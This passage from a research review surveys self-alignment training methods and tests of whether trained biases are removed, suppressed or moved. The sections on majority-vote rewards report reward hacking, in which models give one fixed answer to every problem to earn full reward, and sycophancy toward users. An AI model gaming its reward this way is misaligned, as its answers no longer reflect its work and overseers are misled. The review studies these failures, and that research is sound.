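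The method uses no gold labels, but people wrote the judging prompts, which specify what the model should prefer, such as the more positive continuation. The other two tasks were following general instructions and summarising forum posts. None of the four tasks tests factual recall on its own, so it remains unclear whether a cycle among competing birth dates would help find the true one.

### Writing and grading its own training data

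*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) trained a model on its own rankings in repeated rounds. Developers usually freeze a reward model before training with it, which limits what that training can achieve. Yuan and colleagues hoped a model that grades itself would become a better judge as it improved at following instructions.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, keeping only grades that ranked the responses in the same order as human raters had. In each later round, the model writes four responses to every new prompt and grades each one three times, out of 5, for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores form a preference pair, and DPO on these pairs produces the next version of the model.

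| Version | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Agreement with human rankings (%) | Natural Questions (%) | Relative response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, trained on the human data | 9.94 | 78.7 | 35.48 | 1.0 |
| Second | 15.38 | 80.4 | 33.07 | 1.4 |
| Third | 20.44 | 81.7 | 31.86 | 2.3 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge. The second column shows how often the model ranked a pair of responses the same way people did. A model trained on the 3,200 answers alone agreed with people 65.1% of the time, and adding the human-ranked grading examples raised this to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training added another three percentage points. Agreement also depended on the grading prompt. With a differently worded five-point scale, the model trained on answers alone agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs.

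Responses more than doubled in length, and automatic judges tend to give longer answers higher scores. Yuan and colleagues say length may explain part of the improvement. They also compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model wrote each response, and their preferences followed the same trend as GPT-4's.

By contrast, the model's factual recall declined over the two rounds. Its score fell by 3.6 points on Natural Questions and from 57.51 to 53.13 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Yuan and colleagues describe performance on such benchmarks as roughly stable and point out that their training prompts had little to do with these tests. Still, training a model to write answers it rates as useful and clear doesn't necessarily teach it to recall facts.

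Improvements were also smaller in mathematics and reasoning, and the researchers infer from this that self-rewarding mainly helps a model use what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics. It has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

Besides the human examples, the method relies on two other models. Llama 2-Chat 70B writes the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compares saved versions of the model to determine when each round of training should stop.

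### Softer labels when two rounds disagree

Smaller models may stop benefiting sooner. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) report that gains in models of about 7 billion parameters can diminish after several rounds, and they suspect overconfident labels are the cause. When two responses are equally good, the judge still has to choose a winner, and DPO then trains the model to distinguish them. The next round starts from that arbitrary preference and can strengthen it.

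Because small models are poor at grading from a prompt, CREAM scores each response by its DPO log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the response has become relative to the reference model. This makes the process more circular, since a response that earlier training favoured now scores higher for that reason. To detect doubtful labels, CREAM has the previous round's model rank the same responses. Greater agreement between the two rankings gives a higher value of $C$ in the loss

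$$
\mathcal{L} = C\,\ell(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\ell(y_l, y_w)
$$

where $\ell(y_w, y_l)$ is the DPO loss when $y_w$ is the preferred response, and $\ell(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the preference reversed.

If $C$ is 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss, which keeps falling as the model favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly. If $C$ is 0.8, the loss is lowest when the modelled probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is 0.8, and greater certainty raises it. If $C$ is 0.5, the loss is lowest when the odds between the two responses are the same as in the reference model, so the pair doesn't train the model to favour either response more than the reference model does.

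Wang and colleagues report that CREAM improved both the consistency of the rewards and the quality of the model's responses. It needs no external judge, although their framework also allows fine-tuning on outside responses. They prove that a simpler version without the softened labels converges if it alternates between labelling pairs and training on them. But the proof only concerns the loss, so the labels can still be wrong. Agreement between rounds doesn't guarantee correct labels either, because each version of a model inherits many of the previous version's misconceptions.

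### Removing the outside prompts

In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) also let the model write its own prompts. Their method, Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO), gives the model a short description of a person, such as a political analyst who specialises in El Salvador, and has it write a request that person might make. The model then writes two responses and ranks them. SAO trains the model on these rankings with SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and adjusts for response length by comparing average log-probability per token. Yin and colleagues presented the method at the ACL conference in July 2026, but their experiments use models from 2024.

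With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Gemma-2-9B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 38.1% to 66.0%, and Llama-3-8B's from 22.6% to 39.0%. Corrected for response length, the win rate rose from 51.1% to 69.2% for Gemma and from 22.9% to 33.3% for Llama. Average scores on six tests with objective answers hardly changed, going from 74.28 to 74.41 for Gemma and from 68.19 to 68.20 for Llama. On TruthfulQA, Gemma gained 2.6 points and Llama lost 2.1. GPT-4 Turbo prefers both models' answers more often after training, but neither model seems to have become much better or worse at recalling facts.

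Yin and colleagues then varied which model wrote the responses and which judged them. Each row below shows the result of training Gemma on about 10,000 pairs, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the final evaluator.

| Responses written by | Preferences from | Win rate (%) | Length-corrected win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before training | | 39.30 | 56.50 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 74.06 | 70.28 |
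| Llama-3-8B | Gemma | 72.73 | 67.30 |
| Gemma | Llama-3-8B | 34.35 | 58.39 |
| Gemma | GPT-4o-mini | 68.51 | 71.54 |
| Gemma | GPT-4o | 52.80 | 63.37 |
| Gemma | Random choice | 8.82 | Not reported |

Which model ranked the responses mattered far more than which model wrote them. Gemma improved almost as much from Llama's responses as from its own, provided that Gemma ranked them. Random labels badly hurt performance. ContraSolver's random pairs were less harmful because the model still chose the winner in each pair. Yin and colleagues conclude that Gemma's own feedback was the best, but GPT-4o-mini's feedback led to a slightly higher length-corrected score.

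Response length seems to have mattered in the second round as well. Gemma's win rate rose from 74.06% to 86.46%, but its length-corrected rate rose only from about 70% to 74.13%. When the researchers always labelled the shorter response as better, the win rate fell to 3.29%, so the uncorrected measure evidently favours long answers.

The benefit can disappear when the model is a weaker judge. After SAO, Llama-3.2-3B's win rate fell from 24.97% to 22.05%, although the drop could be noise because the standard deviations are about 1.5 points. The smaller Gemma-2-2B improved from 41.74% to 49.13%, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model can judge its own responses well enough.

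In one example from the paper, a user asks for famous actors who began on Broadway. The original Gemma wrongly credits Meryl Streep with a Tony Award for *The Cherry Orchard*. The trained model leaves out that claim and names many more actors, but it lists Emma Stone among those who succeeded on Broadway before becoming film stars. Stone was already well known for her films when she first appeared on Broadway in 2014. The longer answer looks more thorough, so a judge that misses the error has good reason to prefer it.

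SAO comes closest of these methods to using only the model's own data. But its personas come from Persona-Hub, a collection built from web data, and people wrote the four criteria in the judging prompt. Google and Meta had already trained the starting models to follow instructions, which probably explains much of their ability to judge.

In *Self-Steering Optimization*, Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2024) try to avoid self-judgement, which they say often produces inaccurate preference pairs. Their method has a model answer the same question under a good principle and under a bad one, then labels each answer according to the principle used. They also train a separate version of the model to write rejected responses that the original might plausibly give, because a model learns little through DPO from bad answers it would never give. The length-corrected win rate of a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B rose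 from 20.6% to 35.0% with this method, compared with 22.0% after training on a standard dataset of annotated preferences. Its MMLU score rose only from 65.9 to 66.7. Xiang and colleagues describe this as training without external models, but Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, wrote the principles in their main experiments.

### Growing bias towards a model's own text

A model that scores its own work can come to overestimate it even without further training. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked six models to write an answer, then criticise and revise it over ten steps. A model kept a revision only if it gave the new version a higher score than the old one. The researchers define self-bias as the average difference between the model's score and the true score.

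One graduate student graded 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from each of three models before and after the ten steps. Scores ranged from −25 for a very poor translation to 0 for a perfect one. GPT-4's overestimate of its own translations grew from 8.06 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The student found no measurable improvement in any model's translations.

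One of the sentences is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4's first translation is about four rats without diabetes that have developed it. The student and GPT-4 both scored this translation −11. Two revisions later, the translation refers to "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", which makes the same mistakes in slightly different words. The student again scored it −11, but GPT-4 scored it 0.

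The rule for keeping revisions would cause some of this growth even if the model had no preference for its own writing. If the model's scores contain random errors, a revision is most likely to be kept when the error favours it, so the final scores will be too high on average. Self-rewarding training makes a similar selection when it takes the highest-scoring response as the preferred one. Averaging several grades, as Yuan and colleagues do, reduces random errors but leaves errors that the model makes every time.

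Xu and colleagues found that self-bias was lower in larger models and that accurate external feedback reduced it. Their experiments change the text without updating the model's weights, so they don't measure how quickly the bias would grow during repeated training.

### What sharpening gains and loses

Repeated self-training can also strengthen errors simply by making likely answers more likely. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a form of self-rewarding in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model. In each round, training tries to make the difference between two responses' log-ratios equal to the difference between their previous log-probabilities. If it succeeds exactly, it squares the odds between them:

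$$
\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_{t+1}(y')} = \left(\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}\right)^2
$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the model at round $t$. If a false birth date starts with probability 0.50 and the true one with 0.20, the odds in favour of the false date are 2.5 to 1. They rise to 6.25 to 1 after one round and about 39 to 1 after two. If the true date had started with the same lead, the process would have favoured it just as strongly.

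To see the effect on accuracy, suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it is right 20% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 80%. Training then makes it always give its most frequent answer to each question.

| | 70 questions | 30 questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 60% | 20% | 48% |
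| Accuracy after training | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Accuracy rises by 22 points without the model learning any new facts. It gains 28 correct answers on the first group and loses six on the second. Before training, ten attempts at one of the 30 harder questions would have included the right answer 89% of the time. After training, they never would, so neither a better judge nor another round of voting could recover it. If the majority were wrong on 70 questions instead of 30, the same training would lower accuracy from 32% to 30%.

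Training also removed a warning sign, because the model used to give inconsistent answers to every question and now gives the same answer each time. Even before training, consistency was a misleading guide to accuracy. The model gave its majority answer 80% of the time on questions it usually got wrong and 60% of the time on the others. Methods that rely most on the model's most consistent answers would therefore have started with its errors.

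*SeRL* (2025) treats this concentration of probability as an advantage because, after training, a single response can match the accuracy of a vote among many. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, with a majority-vote reward, the probability of the initially most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct.

### Majority votes as a reward

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested such a reward on competition mathematics. The method samples 32 solutions to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model built for mathematics, and uses the most common final answer as the label. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if it reaches that answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning on these rewards updates the model, and the updated model labels the next batch of problems.

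At first, the results were nearly as good as with gold labels. When trained on MATH, a collection of competition problems, or on older problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the model roughly matched the best accuracy from gold-label training on three separate tests. When trained on the harder DAPO dataset of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the final performance that gold labels produced. With all three training sets, its best accuracy was roughly double that of the original model.

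On DAPO, however, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell steeply, while training with gold labels continued to improve the model. When accuracy fell, the reward and the model's divergence from its starting point both jumped. The model's outputs were now essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. The same thing happened on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

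Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A model that gives every problem the same answer always agrees with the majority of its own samples, so it gets the maximum reward. Unlike sharpening, this collapse can replace correct majority answers with one unrelated to the question.

The collapsed model may still be able to solve the problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. In one, the model is asked how to prepare a sugar solution and correctly calculates 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it is asked for the maximum speed of a wheel and reaches the right formula. Both times, it then gives 0 as its final answer and earns the full reward, because all its other attempts also ended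 in 0. Training on the model's own answers has thus produced a mismatch between what the model can work out and what it answers, which self-alignment is supposed to reduce.

### Preventing collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies. The simplest is to stop training before accuracy falls. Accuracy peaked at about the same point on all the tests, so a small set of problems with gold answers (1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems) was enough to choose when to stop. This method still needs some gold labels, but far fewer than training on them would.

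A second remedy is to take all the majority votes from the original model before training and keep those labels fixed. The labels differ from one problem to the next, so a model can't earn the full reward by giving the same answer to everything. Fixed labels made training much more stable and performed comparably to continually updated ones. But they don't correct the original model's errors, so in the sharpening example they would still teach the model the wrong answer to 30 questions.

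The researchers also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. This considerably delayed reward hacking, and the model kept improving over three passes through the data until it performed about as well as one trained with gold labels on the whole dataset. They selected the problems either by how often the original model matched the gold answer or by how often it gave its own majority answer. Both methods worked, so agreement must have been a reasonable guide to correctness on these problems. The second method needs no gold answers, but it would select the wrong questions in the sharpening example, where the model agrees with itself most when it is wrong.

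Collapse also did less damage when the dataset was tiny. Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, without their answers, and tested it on the same problems. The model soon settled on one answer to each problem, and accuracy stopped changing. They suggest that once all the sampled answers to a problem agree, the reward no longer changes the model, whereas a large dataset keeps supplying new problems on which agreement can still increase.

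Rephrasing the questions can also help. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that when three Qwen models trained on MATH with an ordinary majority-vote reward, the accuracy of their majority answers fell sharply. With the paper's own method, which also uses rephrased questions, that accuracy remained stable on both the original and the rephrased problems. This training would presumably not correct a misconception that the model repeats when a question is rephrased.

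*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) tries to explain when majority-vote rewards can replace verified ones, and says the wider question of when training without labels works is unsettled. It notes that earlier work traced some gains to contamination, where a model had already seen the test problems, or to rewards unrelated to correctness. Shafayat and colleagues used only one model in their experiments, so other models may not show early gains of the same size.

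## Testing whether a trained bias is gone, suppressed or moved

Majority-vote training can raise accuracy for hundreds of steps and then ruin it, so a better score on the trained task is weak evidence that a bias is gone rather than suppressed or moved. Researchers have tried to distinguish these outcomes in three ways. They tested a model that had learned to ignore one kind of misleading hint on biases it hadn't been trained to resist, and most of them affected it less than before. They examined the weights of a model that DPO had made less toxic and found that those producing toxic text had hardly changed. They also measured other social biases after trying to reduce one, and scores for the others got significantly worse in almost a third of cases.

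### Misleading hints that the training didn't include

Language models often agree with a user who is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. If a user writes, "I think she was born in 1951, but what do you think?", a model may agree even though it gives the correct year when the question is neutral. This is a knowledge bias, because the correct answer to the neutral question shows that the model has learned the year.

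Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for such errors, called BCT, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They ask the model a question without any hint and save its step-by-step reasoning and answer. They then add a hint that favours a randomly chosen option and fine-tune the model to give the saved response. Because the option is random, the hint is sometimes right. The aim is for the model to reason independently of the hint, not to always disagree with it.

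The researchers trained a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 examples in which the user suggests an answer. They also included 10,000 ordinary instructions with the model's own responses, so that it would not forget how to follow instructions. They tested it on different sets of questions and on eight biases absent from the training. To measure the effect of additional training alone, they trained a control model on its own answers to questions without suggested answers.

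For most biases, the table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer with the bias in the prompt than without it, in percentage points. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Bias | Original model | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
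| The prompt includes the same question with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Black square beside right answers in the examples, then beside a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Examples in which good bets always happen to win | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong answer inserted into the model's own reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
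| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the trained bias by 86% and the untrained ones by 37% on average. The untrained average fell by 16 points, and the control accounts for 5 of them. The other 11 are good evidence that the model learned to do more than ignore one phrase. Training on 64 versions of the hint, all written by GPT-4, helped. When the researchers used only one version, the untrained biases fell by just 20%.

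Arguments for a wrong answer still easily misled the model, perhaps because it copied their flawed steps into its own reasoning. BCT also had no more effect than the control on sensitivity to option order. Chua and colleagues point out that this bias involves no hint to ignore and that every version of the question must put the options in some order, so the method has no unbiased response to train on.

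Another limit is that learning to ignore misleading hints didn't make the model's answers more stable when questions were reworded. GPT-4 wrote ten versions of each of 600 questions, without misleading hints, and the researchers measured how much the model's answers varied using entropy, which is 0 bits if all ten answers agree. Entropy was 1.01 bits for the original model and 1.10 bits for both the BCT and control models.

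### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

The saved response doesn't have to be correct. The original model's step-by-step answers were right between 58.6% and 91.1% of the time on the four training datasets, so roughly a fifth of the training targets were wrong. If a model gives a false birth date without a hint, BCT teaches it to give the same false date when the user suggests a date, even if the suggested date is true.

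Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and each question then gets a random hint. The hint will be right for about ten of the 40 questions the model gets wrong. Training on those ten examples teaches the model to reject a correct suggestion and keep its own wrong answer.

The accuracy results fit this account. BCT raised accuracy from 48.0% to 59.0% when users suggested wrong answers. Without hints, accuracy was 61.7% before training and 59.4% after, compared with 59.9% for the control. BCT therefore recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to misleading hints but didn't improve accuracy without hints. Because every suggestion in the test was wrong, the results don't show how often the trained model rejects a correct suggestion.

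Chua and colleagues emphasise that the method needs no gold labels. This is true of the responses it trains on, but one variant of the hint uses gold labels, because the user says "I don't think the answer is" and then names the correct option.

As a side effect, the model also became worse at tasks where it should reproduce what looks like an error, such as copying a text that contains small mistakes. Its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to ignore instructions that seem misleading. Its score on a general instruction-following test was about the same as before.

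Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied BCT to newer models from Google. They compared it with DPO on pairs in which the preferred response is the model's answer without the hint and the rejected response is its answer with the hint. They also tested activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model to process the shared part of both prompts in the same way internally, rather than to write the same response. These are the percentages of questions on which the model did not choose the wrong answer that the user had suggested:

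| Model | Original | DPO | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 73.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

BCT helped every model, although Gemini had little room to improve. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini 13 points worse, despite using the same preferred responses as BCT. This may be because Gemini already resisted most hints, so its preferred and rejected responses often reached the same answer and DPO trained it on differences in wording.

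BCT changed accuracy little on MMLU questions without hints. Gemini's fell from 90.3% to 89.1%. But when the researchers trained Gemini on old responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of its own, its accuracy fell to 66.4%. Training a model on its own answers seems to preserve what it knows, though it also preserves its mistakes. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training assumes the model already behaves well without the misleading cue.

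The paper also found that similar behaviour can have different internal causes. As BCT made Gemma 3 4B's responses to hinted and neutral prompts more alike, the model's internal activations for the two prompts moved further apart. ACT brought the activations together but hardly improved the model on BCT's training objective. Both methods reduced sycophancy by about the same amount, so testing only the model's answers could not have distinguished them.

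### What DPO left inside GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO changes inside a model by training GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, to write less toxic text. In each layer of such a model, a component called the MLP block adds up thousands of stored vectors:

$$
\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)
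$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state that enters the block. Each value vector $v_i$ makes some words more likely and others less likely. Its key vector $k_i$ determines which hidden states trigger it, and the function $f$ turns negative inputs into values close to zero. The researchers trained a linear probe on more than 560,000 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. They found that many of the value vectors that point in the probe's direction make insults and obscenities more likely.

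GPT-2 wrote both responses in all 24,576 preference pairs by continuing sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred response was its ordinary continuation, and the rejected one was a continuation it wrote while the probe steered its activations towards toxicity. As in much self-alignment, the model wrote its own training data, but the distinction between preferred and rejected responses came from the labelled comments.

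DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, but it barely changed the weights. The weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99 throughout the model (1 means that two vectors point the same way), including for the toxic value vectors. The model activated those toxic vectors less strongly after training because small changes across many earlier layers added up to a shift in the hidden state, away from the regions that trigger them.

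Suppose, for example, that $k_i \cdot x$ is 2 before training and −1 after. With GPT-2's version of $f$, the multiplier $m_i$ falls from 1.95 to −0.16. The toxic vector $v_i$ is still there but now has little effect on the output. If the hidden state returned to its old position, it would trigger $v_i$ again.

Lee and colleagues confirmed this by making a few of the toxic vectors easier to trigger, without retraining the model. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had started, while the model's general fluency stayed the same. This is direct evidence that the toxicity had been suppressed. It is weaker evidence that DPO had worked by keeping those particular vectors from being triggered, because strengthening them could make a model toxic however DPO had reduced its toxicity.

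### A more distributed explanation

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons, using GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They call each pair of key and value vectors a neuron. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. If the explanation were right, this should have reproduced most of DPO's reduction in toxicity. It reproduced 23.9% of the reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

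The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Neurons that push towards toxicity became less active, and neurons that push away from it became more active, including many whose activations were initially slightly negative. Copying all the shifts that reduced toxicity into the original GPT-2 lowered its toxicity score to 0.139, compared with 0.210 after DPO. This improved on DPO because almost half of all neurons had moved in the wrong direction during DPO, and the researchers left those shifts out. These scores come from a different toxicity classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

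Yang and colleagues agree that DPO suppresses harmful capabilities but give a different account of where this happens. They describe the capabilities as thinly masked and suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back. Their patching experiments add DPO's changes to the original models but do not disturb the trained ones, so they infer this fragility in the three larger models rather than testing it.

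*Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (2024) introduces AlignEZ, which makes a similar kind of change without training. The model generates its own noisy preference pairs, and AlignEZ uses them to find the parts of the model's hidden states that distinguish desired from undesired responses. While the model writes an answer, AlignEZ strengthens the parts linked to desired responses and weakens those linked to undesired ones. It can adjust three kinds of preference at once, and the paper reports that it can also speed up DPO.

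AlignEZ leaves the weights unchanged, so the original behaviour returns as soon as the editing stops. It therefore cannot remove a bias, but it also makes no permanent change that could disturb the model's other knowledge. DPO changes the weights permanently, but in GPT-2 the result worked much like an edit that is always on. AlignEZ also depends on contrasts that the model generates itself, whereas the toxic examples for GPT-2 depended on a probe trained with outside labels.

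Toxicity in a small model is only indirect evidence about factual bias. A single direction in the hidden state captured much of what makes text toxic, and the same few obscenities appear in many contexts. A false birth date, however, concerns one person, and there may be no common direction for "false date" that DPO could avoid. Yang and colleagues expect similar groups of neurons to appear when DPO trains a model to prefer facts to misinformation, but they leave that test to future work. The toxicity results do show that a very small change in the weights can produce a large change in output, and that caution applies to factual bias too.

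### When reducing one bias affects others

A bias can also move, as when Llama-2-7B's longer biographies contained more false claims. Repeated training could then amplify the new error before anyone measured it. Social bias benchmarks offer a more systematic way to look for such effects because they cover several biases in the same format.

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four methods of reducing bias, none of them preference training, on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of 160 experiments, they used one method on one model to target bias about gender, race, religion or profession, then measured all four biases. One method asks the model in the prompt to avoid a stereotype, and another, BiasEdit, changes a small part of the weights. The other two subtract a "bias direction" from the model's hidden states, one in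 a single layer and the other in the last five.

To find the direction for gender, for example, the researchers compare the hidden states for phrases such as "He is" and "She is". If $v$ is that direction, with length 1, the edited hidden state is

$$
h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v
$$

Removing one bias along its direction can affect other biases if their directions overlap. Suppose the unit vectors for race and religion have a dot product of 0.5. Removing 2 units along the race direction then changes the religion component by 1 unit, which may increase or reduce the religious bias depending on where it started.

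The test, StereoSet, gives a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something unrelated. The coherence score (LMS) is the percentage of cases in which the model finds one of the two relevant continuations more likely than the unrelated one. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which it finds the stereotype more likely than its opposite, so 50 means no overall preference. A combined score, ICAT, rewards both coherence and balance:

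$$
\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100-\text{SS})}{50}
$$

A model with a coherence score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has an ICAT of 72. An intervention that brings the stereotype score to 50 removes the preference for stereotypes, but if it also lowers coherence to 70, ICAT falls to 70, a worse overall result.

ICAT improved significantly for the targeted bias in 33 of 160 experiments (20.6%). For untargeted biases, it worsened significantly in about 151 of 480 measurements (31.5%). This rate of side effects is substantial, but well below the "majority of experimental runs" mentioned in the paper's conclusion.

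BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its experiments, the prompt in 45.0%, the five-layer edit in 42.5% and the single-layer edit in 35%. BiasEdit's figure may be inflated because only BiasEdit trained on StereoSet examples. A lower score can also mean a larger bias, since a model that falls from 52 to 40 now prefers the opposite of the stereotype by more than it had preferred the stereotype.

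Some of what looks like a bias moving elsewhere may be general damage. Average ICAT for professions fell by 3.16 points when Chand and colleagues targeted profession bias and by 3.20 points when they targeted race bias. Coherence also fell in seven of the ten models. However, they found many cases where the stereotype score fell for the targeted bias and rose for another, which is better evidence that bias moved. The largest changes, good and bad, were in religion, but its test had only 78 examples, so a different choice on one moves the score by 1.3 points.

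Side effects can also be helpful. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that training small models related to BERT against gender and race bias also improved their scores for nationality, religion and other categories. But TinyBERT's overall stereotype score went from 58.16 to 46.22, which is closer to the neutral score of 50 but reverses its preference. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that when Llama 3 8B was prompted to revise its own answers, its existing biases carried over less for nationality and physical appearance, more for sexual orientation, and about as much as before for age, religion and socio-economic status.

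Even the targeted bias can change direction when the wording changes. *BiasEdit* (2025), which introduced the editing method, tested four models after replacing key terms with synonyms. Eight of the twelve stereotype scores moved closer to the neutral score of 50. However, Mistral-7B's gender score rose from 48.20 to 58.17, and its religion score rose from 53.54 to 58.17.

### Telling removal from suppression

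Suppose developers have trained a model on its own judgements so that it no longer gives a particular set of false birth dates. Each kind of test would rule out only some of the possible explanations for the change.

| Test | What failure would establish | What success would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| New people, wordings and misleading hints | The bias is still present in some conditions | It may return in conditions nobody tried |
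| Inspection of weights and hidden states | The model still encodes the old date | A different method might find a trace |
| Attempt to restore the old answers | The bias was suppressed, if a control model resists the same attempt | Another method might restore them |
| Other facts, biases and abilities | Training introduced or increased another error | The original bias may only be suppressed |

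A trace of the old date doesn't show that the bias remains, because a model may need to represent a common misconception to reject it. Trying to restore the bias is more informative because it tests whether the trace can still affect the output. But almost any model will give a false date after enough training on it, so the test needs a control, ideally a similar model that never had the bias.

The most useful test would therefore combine a wide range of new prompts, scored against gold labels, with a later attempt to restore the bias in both models by the same method. If the new prompts bring back the old dates, training has not removed the bias. If they don't, but a little further training restores the dates much faster than it teaches them to the control, the bias was suppressed. If the two models learn the dates at about the same rate, removal becomes the better explanation, at least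 for the prompts and restoration methods the developers tried. They would also need to check other facts and the model's willingness to answer, because a model that had stopped giving dates altogether could pass the first test.
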